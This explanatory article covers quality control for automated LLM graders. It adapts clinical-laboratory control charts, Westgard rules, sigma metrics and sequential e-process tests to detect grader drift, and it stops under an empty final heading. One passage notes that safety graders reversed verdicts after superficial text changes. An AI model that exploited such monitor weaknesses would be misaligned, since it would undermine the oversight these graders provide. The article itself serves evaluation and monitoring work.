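# Quality control methods for detecting drift in automated model graders

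## What automated graders are and how they drift

An automated grader is a language model or classifier that scores the output of another AI system, the graded system. Researchers often call it an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use graders because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Scores are comparable over time only if the grader keeps scoring the same response the same way, which it may not do. Drift is a sudden or gradual change over time in how a grader, or any measuring instrument, scores the same thing.

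Clinical laboratories dealt with drift decades before AI developers did. The machines that measure glucose or sodium in blood also drift without warning, and since the 1940s laboratories have developed routine checks to detect it. It is less clear which of those checks still work for graders that score text.

### What a grader receives and returns

A grader usually receives the prompt given to the graded system, the system's response, and a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what counts as good or bad. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write grading as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from a finite, ordered set. The verdict may be a score, a preference between two responses, or a flag that marks a response as bad. Because a language model returns text, a small program called a parser must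 then find the verdict in the reply and record it.

Benchmarks are the best-known use of automated graders. On MT-Bench, a grader scores each answer from 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, it compares a model's answers to 500 user prompts with those of a fixed older model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) points out that developers justify many new models and training methods partly by such scores.

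Companies also run graders on live products. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy et al., 2026) describes a monitor at the American retailer Target that samples product recommendations every four hours. OpenAI's o3 model scores each pair of products from 1 to 10, and the monitor flags pairs that score 3 or less. An adult horror paperback recommended alongside a children's board book scored 1, and a cluster of such scores led the team to a fault in the software that fills empty recommendation slots.

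In safety testing, a grader flags responses that are harmful or break a policy. These graders have known weaknesses even before they drift. Ayyagari cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which safety graders reversed their verdicts after superficial changes to a text.

### Why a changed score is ambiguous

When the average score on a dashboard falls, the graded system may have become worse, the grader may have become stricter, or the mix of items may have changed. If users start asking harder questions, for example, scores can fall even though neither the graded system nor the grader has changed. Li (2026) explains in *Who Drifted* that a team that confuses the first two causes may roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real fault as a quirk of the grader.

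An example shows how completely these explanations can overlap. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning it flags 80% of bad responses, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning it clears 95% of good ones. It grades 1,000 responses, of which 100 are bad.

| Situation | Bad responses | Good responses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 900 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 + 45 = 125 |
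| The grader has changed | 100 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95 + 90 = 185 |
| More responses are bad | 180 | 820 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 144 + 41 = 185 |

The dashboard shows 185 flags in both of the lower rows. A reader cannot tell from that total whether the grader changed or bad responses became more common, and an increase in bad responses could come from a worse system or harder prompts.

The changed grader has a systematic error, or bias, which shifts results in one direction. Here it adds 60 flags on the same responses. Random error is scatter between repeated measurements of the same thing. If the original grader scored the same 1,000 responses again, and ten flags disappeared while ten others appeared, the total would still be 125. Random error like this mostly cancels in an average, but systematic error shifts the average by its full amount.

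Target's figures show this ambiguity. Nesen and colleagues rewrote the scoring instructions and response format for o3 but left the task descriptions alone. On roughly 420 product pairs that people had already labelled, the share of pairs flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. Sensitivity fell from 0.753 to 0.584, so o3 caught 45 of the 77 bad recommendations instead of 58. The false positive rate (one minus specificity) barely changed, from 0.126 to 0.117, or about three fewer false flags. Without the labels, the lower flag rate would look like an improvement in the recommendation system. The team knowingly accepted the loss of sensitivity in exchange for replies that a parser could read reliably and a number of alerts that its reviewers could handle.

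The flag rate then moved the other way as the mix of items changed. With the new prompt and the same model, 28.4% of the 1,773 pairs in a live run were flagged. The team attributes the difference to a broader catalogue, more rarely viewed items and different candidate products. Within that run, the flag rate was 13.0% for substitute products and 38.5% for bundles, so a larger share of bundles would by itself raise the overall rate.

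### How much scatter is normal

Detecting drift requires knowing how much a grader's verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Ayyagari fixed the model version, set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of each next word) to zero, and ran identical inputs ten times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, pairs of runs disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts on average. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud services batch and route requests, but did not isolate the cause. Gemini's disagreements largely averaged out, and the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. A few flipped verdicts are therefore weak evidence of drift.

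A stable grader is not necessarily accurate. Chen and colleagues compare a perfectly stable grader to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They edited scientific claims, changing only the style in some edits and whether the claim went beyond its evidence in others. Seven graders correctly kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the style edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. A check that only measures whether a grader repeats its verdicts would pass all seven.

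The checks also make errors. A check's false alarm rate is how often it signals a fault when nothing has changed, and even a low rate produces many false alarms if the check runs often. If a daily check has a false alarm rate of 5% and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is about 79%. The false alarm rate differs from the grader's false positive rate, which concerns individual responses.

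### What makes a grader change

The simplest cause of drift is a model name that starts to point to a different model. Google Cloud documents "auto-updated" aliases for its Gemini models, which switch to each new stable version. One name can also cover two versions at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document accompanying an August update, distinguishes July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are used in different products. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in essay scoring and found a shift in severity at every one. The usual advice is to pin the grader, which means always requesting one exact version. Pinning works until the provider withdraws that version, as happened to an older Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to include.

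Editing the scoring prompt can do as much damage, and the team running the grader often makes the edit itself. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports large score shifts on identical saved outputs after changes to the grader's prompt, and advises against pooling scores from different prompt versions. The size of the effect is hard to predict. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction, and one grader's agreement with the correct labels fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The effect differed for a second pairing of grader and graded system, and on hard items even its direction depended on the pairing. At Target, a prompt the team had tuned for o3 was close to useless with GPT-5, whose score fell from 0.836 to 0.528 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad. A team that changes the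 model but keeps its old prompt may have the same problem.

Changing the temperature, one of the decoding settings that control how a model generates text, seems to add mostly random error to a grader's scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, yet the grader ranked the responses about equally well at all three. In *AgentJudgeBench*, moving the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 changed one grader's agreement by at most 0.6 points. Other decoding settings can cause worse problems. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports discarding a pilot study because one misconfigured decoding parameter had hidden the whole effect being studied, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

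The parser is easy to forget because it is ordinary software. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because the model's long, repetitive replies hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. The failures nearly disappeared once Ayyagari forced the replies into a fixed structure. If a pipeline drops unreadable replies, the mix of items changes, and if it counts them as zero, it biases the average. For this reason, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) argue in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that evaluators should keep logs of what the parser did.

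The last cause is a fault in serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that some requests to that OpenAI model returned incomplete or malformed answers for about eleven hours on August 14, 2026. The fault affected the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A grader would normally use that API too.

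### A silent degradation at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a fuller record of a served model getting worse. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had deteriorated. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

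On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users would wait less. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 the company limited the length of replies by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. It reversed all three changes by April 20.

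Anthropic began investigating in early March, but diagnosis was delayed because the reports were hard to tell apart from normal complaints and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. The caching bug got past code review, automated tests and the company's own daily use. Several weeks of testing had also shown no harm from the length limit. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

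Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected, so graders that called the models directly should not have had problems. The Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same models, was affected, so a grader built with it could have been too. The episode involved a changed setting, a software bug and an edited prompt. All three can also happen to a grader, which has no users to report the problem.

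### How a laboratory gets a number from blood

A blood test has a similar chain of steps. To measure glucose, for example, a laboratory spins the sample to separate the cells from the liquid, and an analyser mixes a few microlitres of the liquid with chemical reagents. In one common method, enzymes in the reagents convert the glucose and produce a compound that absorbs ultraviolet light. The analyser measures how much light the compound absorbs and converts the reading into a concentration with a calibration curve, which staff prepare beforehand from materials of known concentration. If the reagent has deteriorated or the calibration is off, the analyser still reports a concentration. An analyser that reads 10% high will report 5.8 millimoles per litre for a patient whose true value is 5.3. Both values are plausible, but American guidelines class only the higher one as prediabetes in a patient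 who has fasted.

A drifted grader can be hard to notice because it still returns normal-looking scores, such as 7 out of 10. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as a term for any failure in which the measurements look the same as in a healthy system, and lists silent updates by model providers among the causes. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems, and 53% of them fit this definition. The collection is small and one independent researcher assembled it, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

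Laboratories rely on three kinds of checks, all covered in Plebani's *Internal quality control and external quality assurance* (2022). The first uses control samples, which have a known or stable value and are measured repeatedly. Since the 1950s, laboratories have plotted these results on a chart over time, and a result outside preset control limits triggers an alarm. The equivalent for an automated grader is a control item, a frozen response with a fixed human label.

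The second family, patient-based quality control, needs no special material. The laboratory tracks averages or proportions of real patient results, because the average glucose of several hundred patients should not jump overnight. If it does, the patients may have changed instead of the analyser, and a dashboard of live scores has the same weakness. Plebani presents this method as a complement to control samples.

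The third family of methods, comparison between laboratories, is the oldest of the three in Plebani's account, dating to a survey that Belk and Sunderman published in 1947. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results, which can expose an error that a laboratory's own controls miss. The nearest equivalent for automated grading would be having several graders score the same responses.

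Plebani cites surveys from 2017 and 2021 in which many laboratories were still applying obsolete control rules, despite their long experience with quality control.

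## The control chart in the clinical laboratory

The control chart came to medicine from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, set out the method in a 1931 book. Every process varies a little, so Shewhart proposed measuring the ordinary variation first and looking for a fault only when a result fell well outside it. Factories took small groups of products off the line and plotted each group's average and range (the gap between the highest and lowest value) over time.

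In 1950 two pathologists, Levey and Jennings, brought the chart into the laboratory, as the clinical chemist James Westgard (2011) recounts in *Historical Perspective on Laboratory QC*. They proposed measuring a patient's sample twice and charting the mean and range of the pair. The range usefully showed how closely the two measurements agreed, but the mean was not useful because each sample came from a different patient, so it moved for reasons unrelated to the instrument. Two years later Henry and Segalove solved this by pooling patient samples into a stable control sample, measuring it repeatedly and plotting each result. Laboratories now use Henry and Segalove's version but still call it a Levey–Jennings chart.

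### Building a chart

A laboratory first obtains enough of one batch of control material to last about a year, then measures it on at least 20 different days while the instrument is working normally. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, warn against simply adopting the values printed in the manufacturer's leaflet, because each laboratory has its own mean and scatter.

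Suppose 20 measurements of a glucose control have a mean of 5.00 millimoles per litre and a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of scatter, of 0.10. Staff calculate the SD by squaring each result's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by 19 (one less than the number of results) and taking the square root. On a chart, they draw a line at 5.00 and others at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side, so the 2 SD limits are 4.80 and 5.20 and the 3 SD limits are 4.70 and 5.30. Each day they measure the control again and plot the result. If the results follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, about 68% of points will fall within 1 SD of the mean, 95% within 2 SD and 99.7% within 3 SD.

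These first limits are rough, because an SD calculated from 20 results is uncertain by about 16%. Laboratories therefore recalculate the SD as results accumulate. The measurements also need to be spread over different days, because results from a single afternoon leave out the variation between days and make the limits too narrow. Winkel and Zhang, in *Serial Correlation of Quality Control Data*, warn that when each day's error resembles the previous day's, an ordinary chart can give more false alarms and fewer true ones.

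Most laboratories run at least two controls, for example one with a normal concentration and one with a high one, because an instrument can go wrong in only part of its range. Gruber and colleagues recommend placing at least one control near the concentration at which doctors make a decision. They also advise against using the same material for calibration and control. If that material is faulty, the control may still give the expected result.

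### Why neither 2 SD nor 3 SD is enough

For decades many laboratories rejected a run, meaning a batch of measurements, whenever a control fell outside 2 SD. With one control per run, this rule causes a false alarm in about 4.6% of runs. The rate rises to 8.9% with two controls and 13.0% with three, according to Gruber and colleagues, and to 17.0% with four by the same calculation. The problem became serious in the 1960s and 1970s, when analysers began to run up to 20 tests at once. If a laboratory uses two controls for each of 20 tests, and the errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm every time it runs its controls.

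Shewhart had treated 2 SD as a warning, and factories took action at 3 SD. With a 3 SD limit, a single control gives a false alarm only about once in 370 measurements, but it is slow to detect real faults. Suppose the glucose instrument starts to read 2 SD too high, so that the control averages 5.20. The upper limit of 5.30 is now only 1 SD above the average, and if results follow a bell curve, about 16% of them will exceed it. A laboratory measuring this control once a day would wait about six days, on average, for an alarm.

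### Westgard's rules

In 1981 Westgard and colleagues published a method for combining several rules that each rarely give a false alarm. The shorthand 2-2s means two results beyond the same 2 SD limit. The definitions below follow Westgard's *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*.

| Rule | Condition | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One result is beyond 2 SD | Warning: check the other rules |
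| 1-3s | One result is beyond 3 SD | Random error |
| R-4s | Within one run, one result is above +2 SD and another is below −2 SD | Random error |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row are beyond the same 2 SD limit | Systematic error |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row are beyond the same 1 SD limit | Systematic error |
| 10-x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean | Systematic error |

Several moderately high results in a row can be stronger evidence of a systematic error than one very high result. If nothing has changed, the chance that two given results both fall beyond the same 2 SD limit is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that ten given results all fall on one side of the mean is about 1 in 500. Breaking the R-4s rule is instead a sign of scatter, because a single shift cannot easily push one control far up and another far down at the same time. The rule applies only within a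 run, because a shift in the instrument between days could also make results differ that widely.

The following invented series shows how the rules apply to two glucose controls. Each figure is the number of SDs from that control's mean, so +2.2 for the normal control is a reading of 5.22. The rules treat the two controls as one sequence. After a rejected run, staff correct the fault and start counting again.

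| Run | Normal control | High control | Rule broken | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | None | Accept |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.4 | 1-2s only | Warning, accept |
| 3 | −0.6 | +3.4 | 1-3s | Reject, random error |
| 4 | +2.1 | −2.3 | R-4s | Reject, random error |
| 5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | None | Accept |
| 6 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 4-1s | Reject, systematic error |
| 7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | 2-2s | Reject, systematic error |
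| 8 | −0.4 | −0.7 | None | Accept |
| 9 | −0.2 | −0.9 | None | Accept |
| 10 | −1.1 | −0.3 | None | Accept |
| 11 | −0.6 | −0.5 | None | Accept |
| 12 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 10-x | Reject, systematic error |

After run 3 the staff suspect an air bubble and clean the sampling probe. The scatter returns in run 4, so they replace the probe. Runs 5 and 6 give four moderately high results in a row, and the staff recalibrate. They enter a wrong calibration value, which makes the error worse in run 7. A second recalibration slightly overcorrects, but the overcorrection takes five more runs to detect because no single result in runs 8 to 12 is unusual.

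Staff who plot results by hand often save time by checking the other rules only after a 1-2s warning. They would have accepted runs 6 and 12, in which no result was beyond 2 SD. Westgard describes the same problem in a worked cholesterol example in *QC – The Multirule Interpretation*, and notes that the warning step is unnecessary when a computer applies the rules.

### How much the rules help

In *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020) simulated a million measurements for each size of shift, using a single control. The table shows how the chance of an alarm per measurement changed as they added rules one at a time.

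| Rules in use | No shift (false alarm) | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift | 3 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 0.27% | 2.3% | 15.8% | 50.0% |
| Add 2-2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 58.6% |
| Add 4-1s | 0.46% | 6.0% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| Add 10-x | 0.55% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| Add R-4s | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |

The full set of rules nearly doubles the chance of catching a 2 SD shift, and most of the gain comes from 2-2s and 4-1s. Walker and colleagues doubt that 10-x is worth including, and would leave R-4s out of any set meant to detect shifts. R-4s might still help detect increased scatter, which clinical laboratories, unlike other industries, generally do not monitor on a separate chart.

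The simulation also shows that the broken rule does not reliably indicate the type of error. A large enough shift will break 1-3s, even though textbooks associate that rule with random error. When Walker and colleagues applied all the rules, checking 1-3s first, it accounted for 55% of the alarms for a 2 SD shift and 84% for a 3 SD shift. Staff who took those alarms as signs of random error would look for the wrong fault.

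Some statisticians prefer a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up each result's deviation from the expected mean. After ten measurements, a steady shift of 1 SD brings the total to 10 SD on average, whereas random error alone would typically leave it within about 3 SD of zero. Walker and colleagues report that these charts can detect more errors with fewer false alarms, but that clinical laboratories rarely use them.

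### The sigma metric

If a chart's limits are based only on an instrument's own scatter, a poor instrument passes because its large SD produces wide limits. Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, make this criticism of the early charts, whose limits had no connection to what doctors needed from a result.

The sigma metric adds that connection. A laboratory first decides on an allowable error, the largest error that would not affect a medical decision. It then calculates

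sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / SD

with all three quantities in the same unit, usually per cent. The result is the number of SDs that fit between the instrument's current average and the point where errors start to matter.

Westgard (2003), in *Internal quality control*, gives the example of a cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10%, a bias of 1% and an SD of 2%. Its sigma is (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5. Subtracting 1.65 gives the critical shift that the controls must detect, 2.85 SD. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.65 SD above the mean, so after a shift of this size one patient result in 20 would exceed the allowable error. Westgard's target is a 90% chance of detecting the critical shift in a single run, with false alarms in no more than 5% of runs. For the cholesterol test, two controls are too few to meet this target, but four are enough with a suitable set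 of rules.

At a sigma of 6, the critical shift is 4.35 SD, and a simple 3 SD limit with two controls catches it about 99% of the time. At a sigma of 3, the critical shift is only 1.35 SD, and the same check catches it about 10% of the time. *Practical application of Westgard Sigma rules with run size* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the following scheme to 18 tests at a Chinese hospital.

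| Sigma | Rules | Control measurements | Patient samples between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1-3s | 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 to 6 | 1-3s, 2-2s, R-4s | 2 | 450 |
| 4 to 5 | 1-3s, 2-2s, R-4s, 4-1s | 4 | 200 |
| Below 4 | All of these and 8-x (eight in a row on one side) | 4 | 45 |

Uric acid had a sigma of 10.8 and calcium had 2.9 on the same analyser at the lower control concentration. The laboratory could check uric acid every 1,000 samples but had to check calcium every 45. Chloride had a sigma just below 1, because its bias of 2.97% used up most of the 4% allowable error. More frequent checks would not improve that test, since they only detect changes from its usual performance.

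Two laboratories with the same equipment may also need different schemes. *The Application of Six Sigma to Assess the Analytical Performance* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six laboratories that used the same model of analyser and the same manufacturer's reagents. For immunoglobulin A, an antibody, sigma at the lower control level ranged from 3.3 to 7.7, so one laboratory would need the strictest scheme and another the lightest.

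The weak point is the allowable error. Gruber and colleagues note that it has no generally accepted values and that each laboratory director has to choose one for each test. Westgard's cholesterol example uses the American limit of 10%, which gives the method a sigma of 4.5. The Chinese limit of 9%, which Peng and colleagues use, lowers the sigma of the same method to 4.0, at the border of the strictest scheme.

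### How laboratories use the rules in practice

Westgard has long complained that laboratories apply quality control to satisfy regulators. He calls it "arbitrary control" when nobody has decided how much error is acceptable. American regulations set a temporary minimum of two controls per day in 1992, and by 2003 the minimum had become normal practice. In Westgard's view, this pushed many laboratories back to the single-rule charts of the 1950s.

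Surveys suggest that practice is uneven. Wheeler, Blasutig and colleagues (2023), in *Quality standards and internal quality control practices in medical laboratories*, surveyed national professional societies about practice in their countries. Westgard rules were in use in 23 of 42 countries, but only 12 of 41 societies reported that every laboratory had written procedures for quality control. These figures reflect the societies' impressions of whole countries, and no North American society replied. Michael, Nabity and colleagues (2022), in *Improving quality control for in‐clinic hematology analyzers*, cite a survey of large American academic hospitals that found "no systematic approach to defining QC rules or frequency". The interval between checks ranged from 2 to 24 hours. Some of these authors work for IDEXX, which sells analysers to veterinary clinics, but the survey they cite was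 not IDEXX's.

Laboratories often make the mistake of using the same rules for every test. *Application of sigma-based quality control rules* describes a laboratory that replaced its single set of rules with rules chosen separately for each of 26 tests. The share of controls that staff had to repeat fell from 5.6% to 2.5%, but this does not by itself prove that the new rules catch as many faults as the old ones.

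Another bad habit is to measure a failed control again and carry on if the second result is acceptable. Gruber and colleagues warn that a repeat is quite likely to pass even when the fault is real. If the instrument has shifted by 2 SD and the alarm limit is 3 SD, the repeat has an 84% chance of falling inside the limits. They recommend testing a fresh vial instead, in case the control material has spoiled, and treating a second failure as a real fault. The laboratory then stops reporting results, corrects the instrument and retests earlier patient samples in batches of ten, working backwards until it reaches a batch that needs no correction.

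The full procedure requires many control measurements. Critics whom Gruber and colleagues cite put them at up to 35% of all measurements, while laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs. Gruber and colleagues conclude that people often quote the rules but comparatively rarely apply them.

### The same chart for a grader

Little published research applies control charts to automated graders. One of the closest proposals is MedJUDGE, a framework for medical graders in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026). It recommends regularly rescoring fixed cases with known answers, alerting when performance deviates from the baseline by more than 5%, and applying process control methods to the scores. It does not include a worked example of a control chart, but the laboratory's steps are easy to follow.

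Suppose a team has 200 control items that people have labeled pass or fail. Like a laboratory's control material, the items should include borderline cases and should not be the examples the team used to tune the grader's prompt. The grader scores all 200 items on each of 20 days, with the model, prompt and settings unchanged. Each day's result is the percentage of verdicts that match the labels.

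Suppose the grader always gets 180 of the 200 items right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. On average it gets 190 right, or 95%. The standard formula for the SD of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points, but the true SD between runs is 1.1 points.

The formula would be correct if the team drew 200 new items for every run. Some draws would then contain more hard items than others, which adds variation. A frozen set always contains the same 20 hard items. The 180 easy items add no variation, because the grader gets them right every time. Each coin toss has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of correct verdicts has a variance of 20 × 0.25 = 5. The SD is √5, or 2.24 items, which is 1.1% of 200. The standard formula gives a variance of 9.5, and the extra 4.5 is the variation that drawing new items would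 add.

The wrong SD makes the chart much less sensitive. With the correct SD, the 3 SD limits trigger an alarm at 183 or fewer correct verdicts, or at 197 or more. (A sudden improvement also means that the grader has changed.) With the SD from the standard formula, they trigger an alarm only at 180 or fewer, or at 200. If an update makes the grader fail seven items it used to get right, the correct limits detect the change in 59% of runs, and the wider limits in 13%.

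A team can estimate the SD between runs without knowing which items have unstable verdicts. If it scores the set twice and the grader's verdicts differ on a fraction d of the n items, the SD is roughly √(d/2n). For the invented grader, d averages 5%, which again gives 1.1 points. Ayyagari measured almost the same rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 0.13%, the SD would be only 0.2 points, and a one-point drop would be a clear signal.

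This shortcut works only if the errors on different items are independent. If a busy server affects many verdicts at once, the real SD will be larger. Measuring the SD directly over 20 days, as the laboratory does, avoids the problem.

A team can then apply Westgard's rules to the daily percentages. The rules suit checks at fixed intervals, such as once a day. Testing for drift after every new response requires a sequential test because, as Li notes, an ordinary significance test loses its error guarantee when rerun at every step. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general case for sequential methods.

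### What the average can hide

A grader can change while its average agreement stays the same. Suppose that after an update, the invented grader judges ten of its 20 coin-toss items correctly every time but fails five items that it used to get right. It gains five correct judgments on average and loses five, so mean agreement stays at 95%. If the five new failures are all responses with dangerous medical advice, the grader has become worse on the most important items.

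Separate charts for good and bad responses would expose some of these changes. Laboratories run controls at two concentrations for a similar reason. In one of Westgard's worked examples, the high-concentration cholesterol control falls below its 2 SD limit twice in a row while the low one remains acceptable, which suggests that the instrument is failing only at high concentrations.

Saving the verdict on every item gives more detail, but one new error on an item is weak evidence of drift. An item that the grader gets wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 baseline runs. Three errors in a row on that item would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is 1 in 8,000 if nothing has changed.

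On a 10-point scale, changes can cancel out even in the average score. If 40% of items used to score 6, and half of those now score 5 and the other half 7, the mean is the same. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing a language model's whole distribution of responses and measuring its distance from later ones. One measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. In this example it is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The framework allows comparison with either the previous period or the original baseline. The baseline is safer for detecting slow drift, because each period may differ only slightly from the one before. This method still misses two items that swap scores, which only an item-by-item comparison would reveal.

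To monitor random error, which mostly cancels in an average, a team can score the control set twice in each run and chart the number of items that get different verdicts. The expected number for the invented grader is ten. The count serves the same purpose as the range on Shewhart's second chart.

### How much error to allow a grader

MedJUDGE's 5% threshold resembles an allowable error, but its basis is unclear. If it means 5 percentage points, the invented grader would cross it only by falling below 180 correct verdicts. The update that spoiled seven items would cause that in only about 6% of runs. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the team does with the scores, just as allowable error in a laboratory depends on what the doctor does with the result.

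A single pass-or-fail verdict is either right or wrong, so an allowable error of a few per cent makes sense only for a total or an average. Suppose a team withdraws a new version of its product if the pass rate on 1,000 live responses falls by 3 points. A 3-point shift in the grader alone could cause a withdrawal, so 3 points is a natural upper bound for the allowable error. If the grader's verdicts on 100 of the 1,000 responses are effectively coin tosses, the SD of the pass rate on repeated scoring is 0.5 points. Because the team only wants to detect change, it can set the bias to zero, as Ricós and colleagues permit. Sigma is then 3 / 0.5 = 6.

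A sigma of 6 would justify the lightest checks in a laboratory, but not for the grader. The critical shift is 4.35 SD of the live pass rate, or about 2.2 points. On the chart of 200 control items, where the pass rate has an SD of 1.1 points, the same shift is less than 2 SD, and a 3 SD limit would catch it in only about 15% of runs. The laboratory scheme works because a control result and a patient result are both single measurements with similar scatter, whereas the grader's live figure averages 1,000 responses and its control figure only 200. Scoring the control set five times and averaging the results would reduce the SD to 0.5 points and raise the chance of detection to about 91%. These estimates assume that the control items shift as much as live responses do, which is sometimes untrue even of laboratory controls.

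The allowable error also affects how often to run the controls. Laboratories run them after known events, such as a new bottle of reagent or a repair, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. For a grader, known events include an edited prompt, a new model version and a parser update. The regular interval should depend on how many live responses the team is willing to rescore if it finds a fault. The team can miss a temporary fault that is shorter than the interval. The GPT-5.6 Terra fault of August 2026 lasted about eleven hours, so it could have started and ended between two daily checks.

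## A monitor that separates a changed grader from a changed system

A chart of control items can show that a grader has changed. But often a team first notices a fall in the live scores, and has to decide whether the grader or the graded system caused it. In June 2026, Li published a monitor that makes this decision automatically, and tested it on two deliberate changes to a grader.

The monitor runs two tests side by side. The main test runs on live responses. A cheap grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every response, and a more expensive one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%, which the test uses to correct the cheap scores. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that quality on some rubric, within some topic, has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level on a scale from 0 to 1.

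The second test checks the expensive grader for changes. For every five live responses, the monitor picks one of 200 control items at random and has the grader score it again. The control responses are frozen, so a worse product cannot affect their scores. A lasting shift in those scores must come from the grader, including its prompt, settings and parser.

### Drift detection as a bet

For each control scoring, Li calculates a gap:

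gap = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The gap is half the grader's score minus the human score, plus 0.5, so it also runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means exact agreement. If people gave a response 0.75 and the grader gives it 0.5, the gap is 0.375. Before monitoring starts, the grader scores all 200 control items, and their average gap becomes the baseline. A grader that has always been more generous than people has a baseline above 0.5, which is not a problem because the test measures only change from the baseline.

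The human scores cancel out of the average change, since the same ones appear in the baseline and in the later gaps. Subtracting them is still useful because it removes much of the difference between good and bad responses, so the gaps scatter less than the raw scores would. The human scores also show whether a changed grader has moved closer to human judgement or further away. Comparing the grader's new score for each control item with its earlier score would probably reduce the scatter even more.

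The test then works like a gambling game. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the grader has become more generous. After each control scoring, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + stake × (gap − baseline)

The bettor must choose the stake before seeing the score. With a baseline of 0.5 and a stake of 2, a gap of 0.55 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.1, and a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.9. If the grader has not changed, the gaps average to the baseline and the bettor cannot expect to make money. If scores have risen, the gains outweigh the losses and compound. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth over time an e-process.

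A second bettor bets that the grader has become harsher. Each rubric has its own pair of bettors, so a grader with five rubrics has ten. Each bettor's stakes are based on the gaps observed so far, and they are small while the grader looks steady and larger once a trend appears.

The alarm sounds when any bettor's wealth reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of rubrics and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. Li sets α to 0.1. With five rubrics, the threshold is (2 × 5) / 0.1, or $100.

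### Why the test can run after every item

In a fair game, no rule for when to stop playing produces an expected profit. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $100. If the chance of ever getting there were 2%, the bettor would expect to end with at least $2, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. The mathematician Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains how it lets researchers check their evidence at any time and stop or continue as they like. With ten bettors at 1% each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

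An ordinary control chart has no such limit, because its false alarms add up for as long as it is used. A 3 SD chart for a single rubric would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm over the 240 control scorings in each of Li's runs. A laboratory can tolerate this because rechecking a control takes minutes. A team that might withdraw a product has more reason to limit the total number of false alarms.

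### How many control scorings a detection takes

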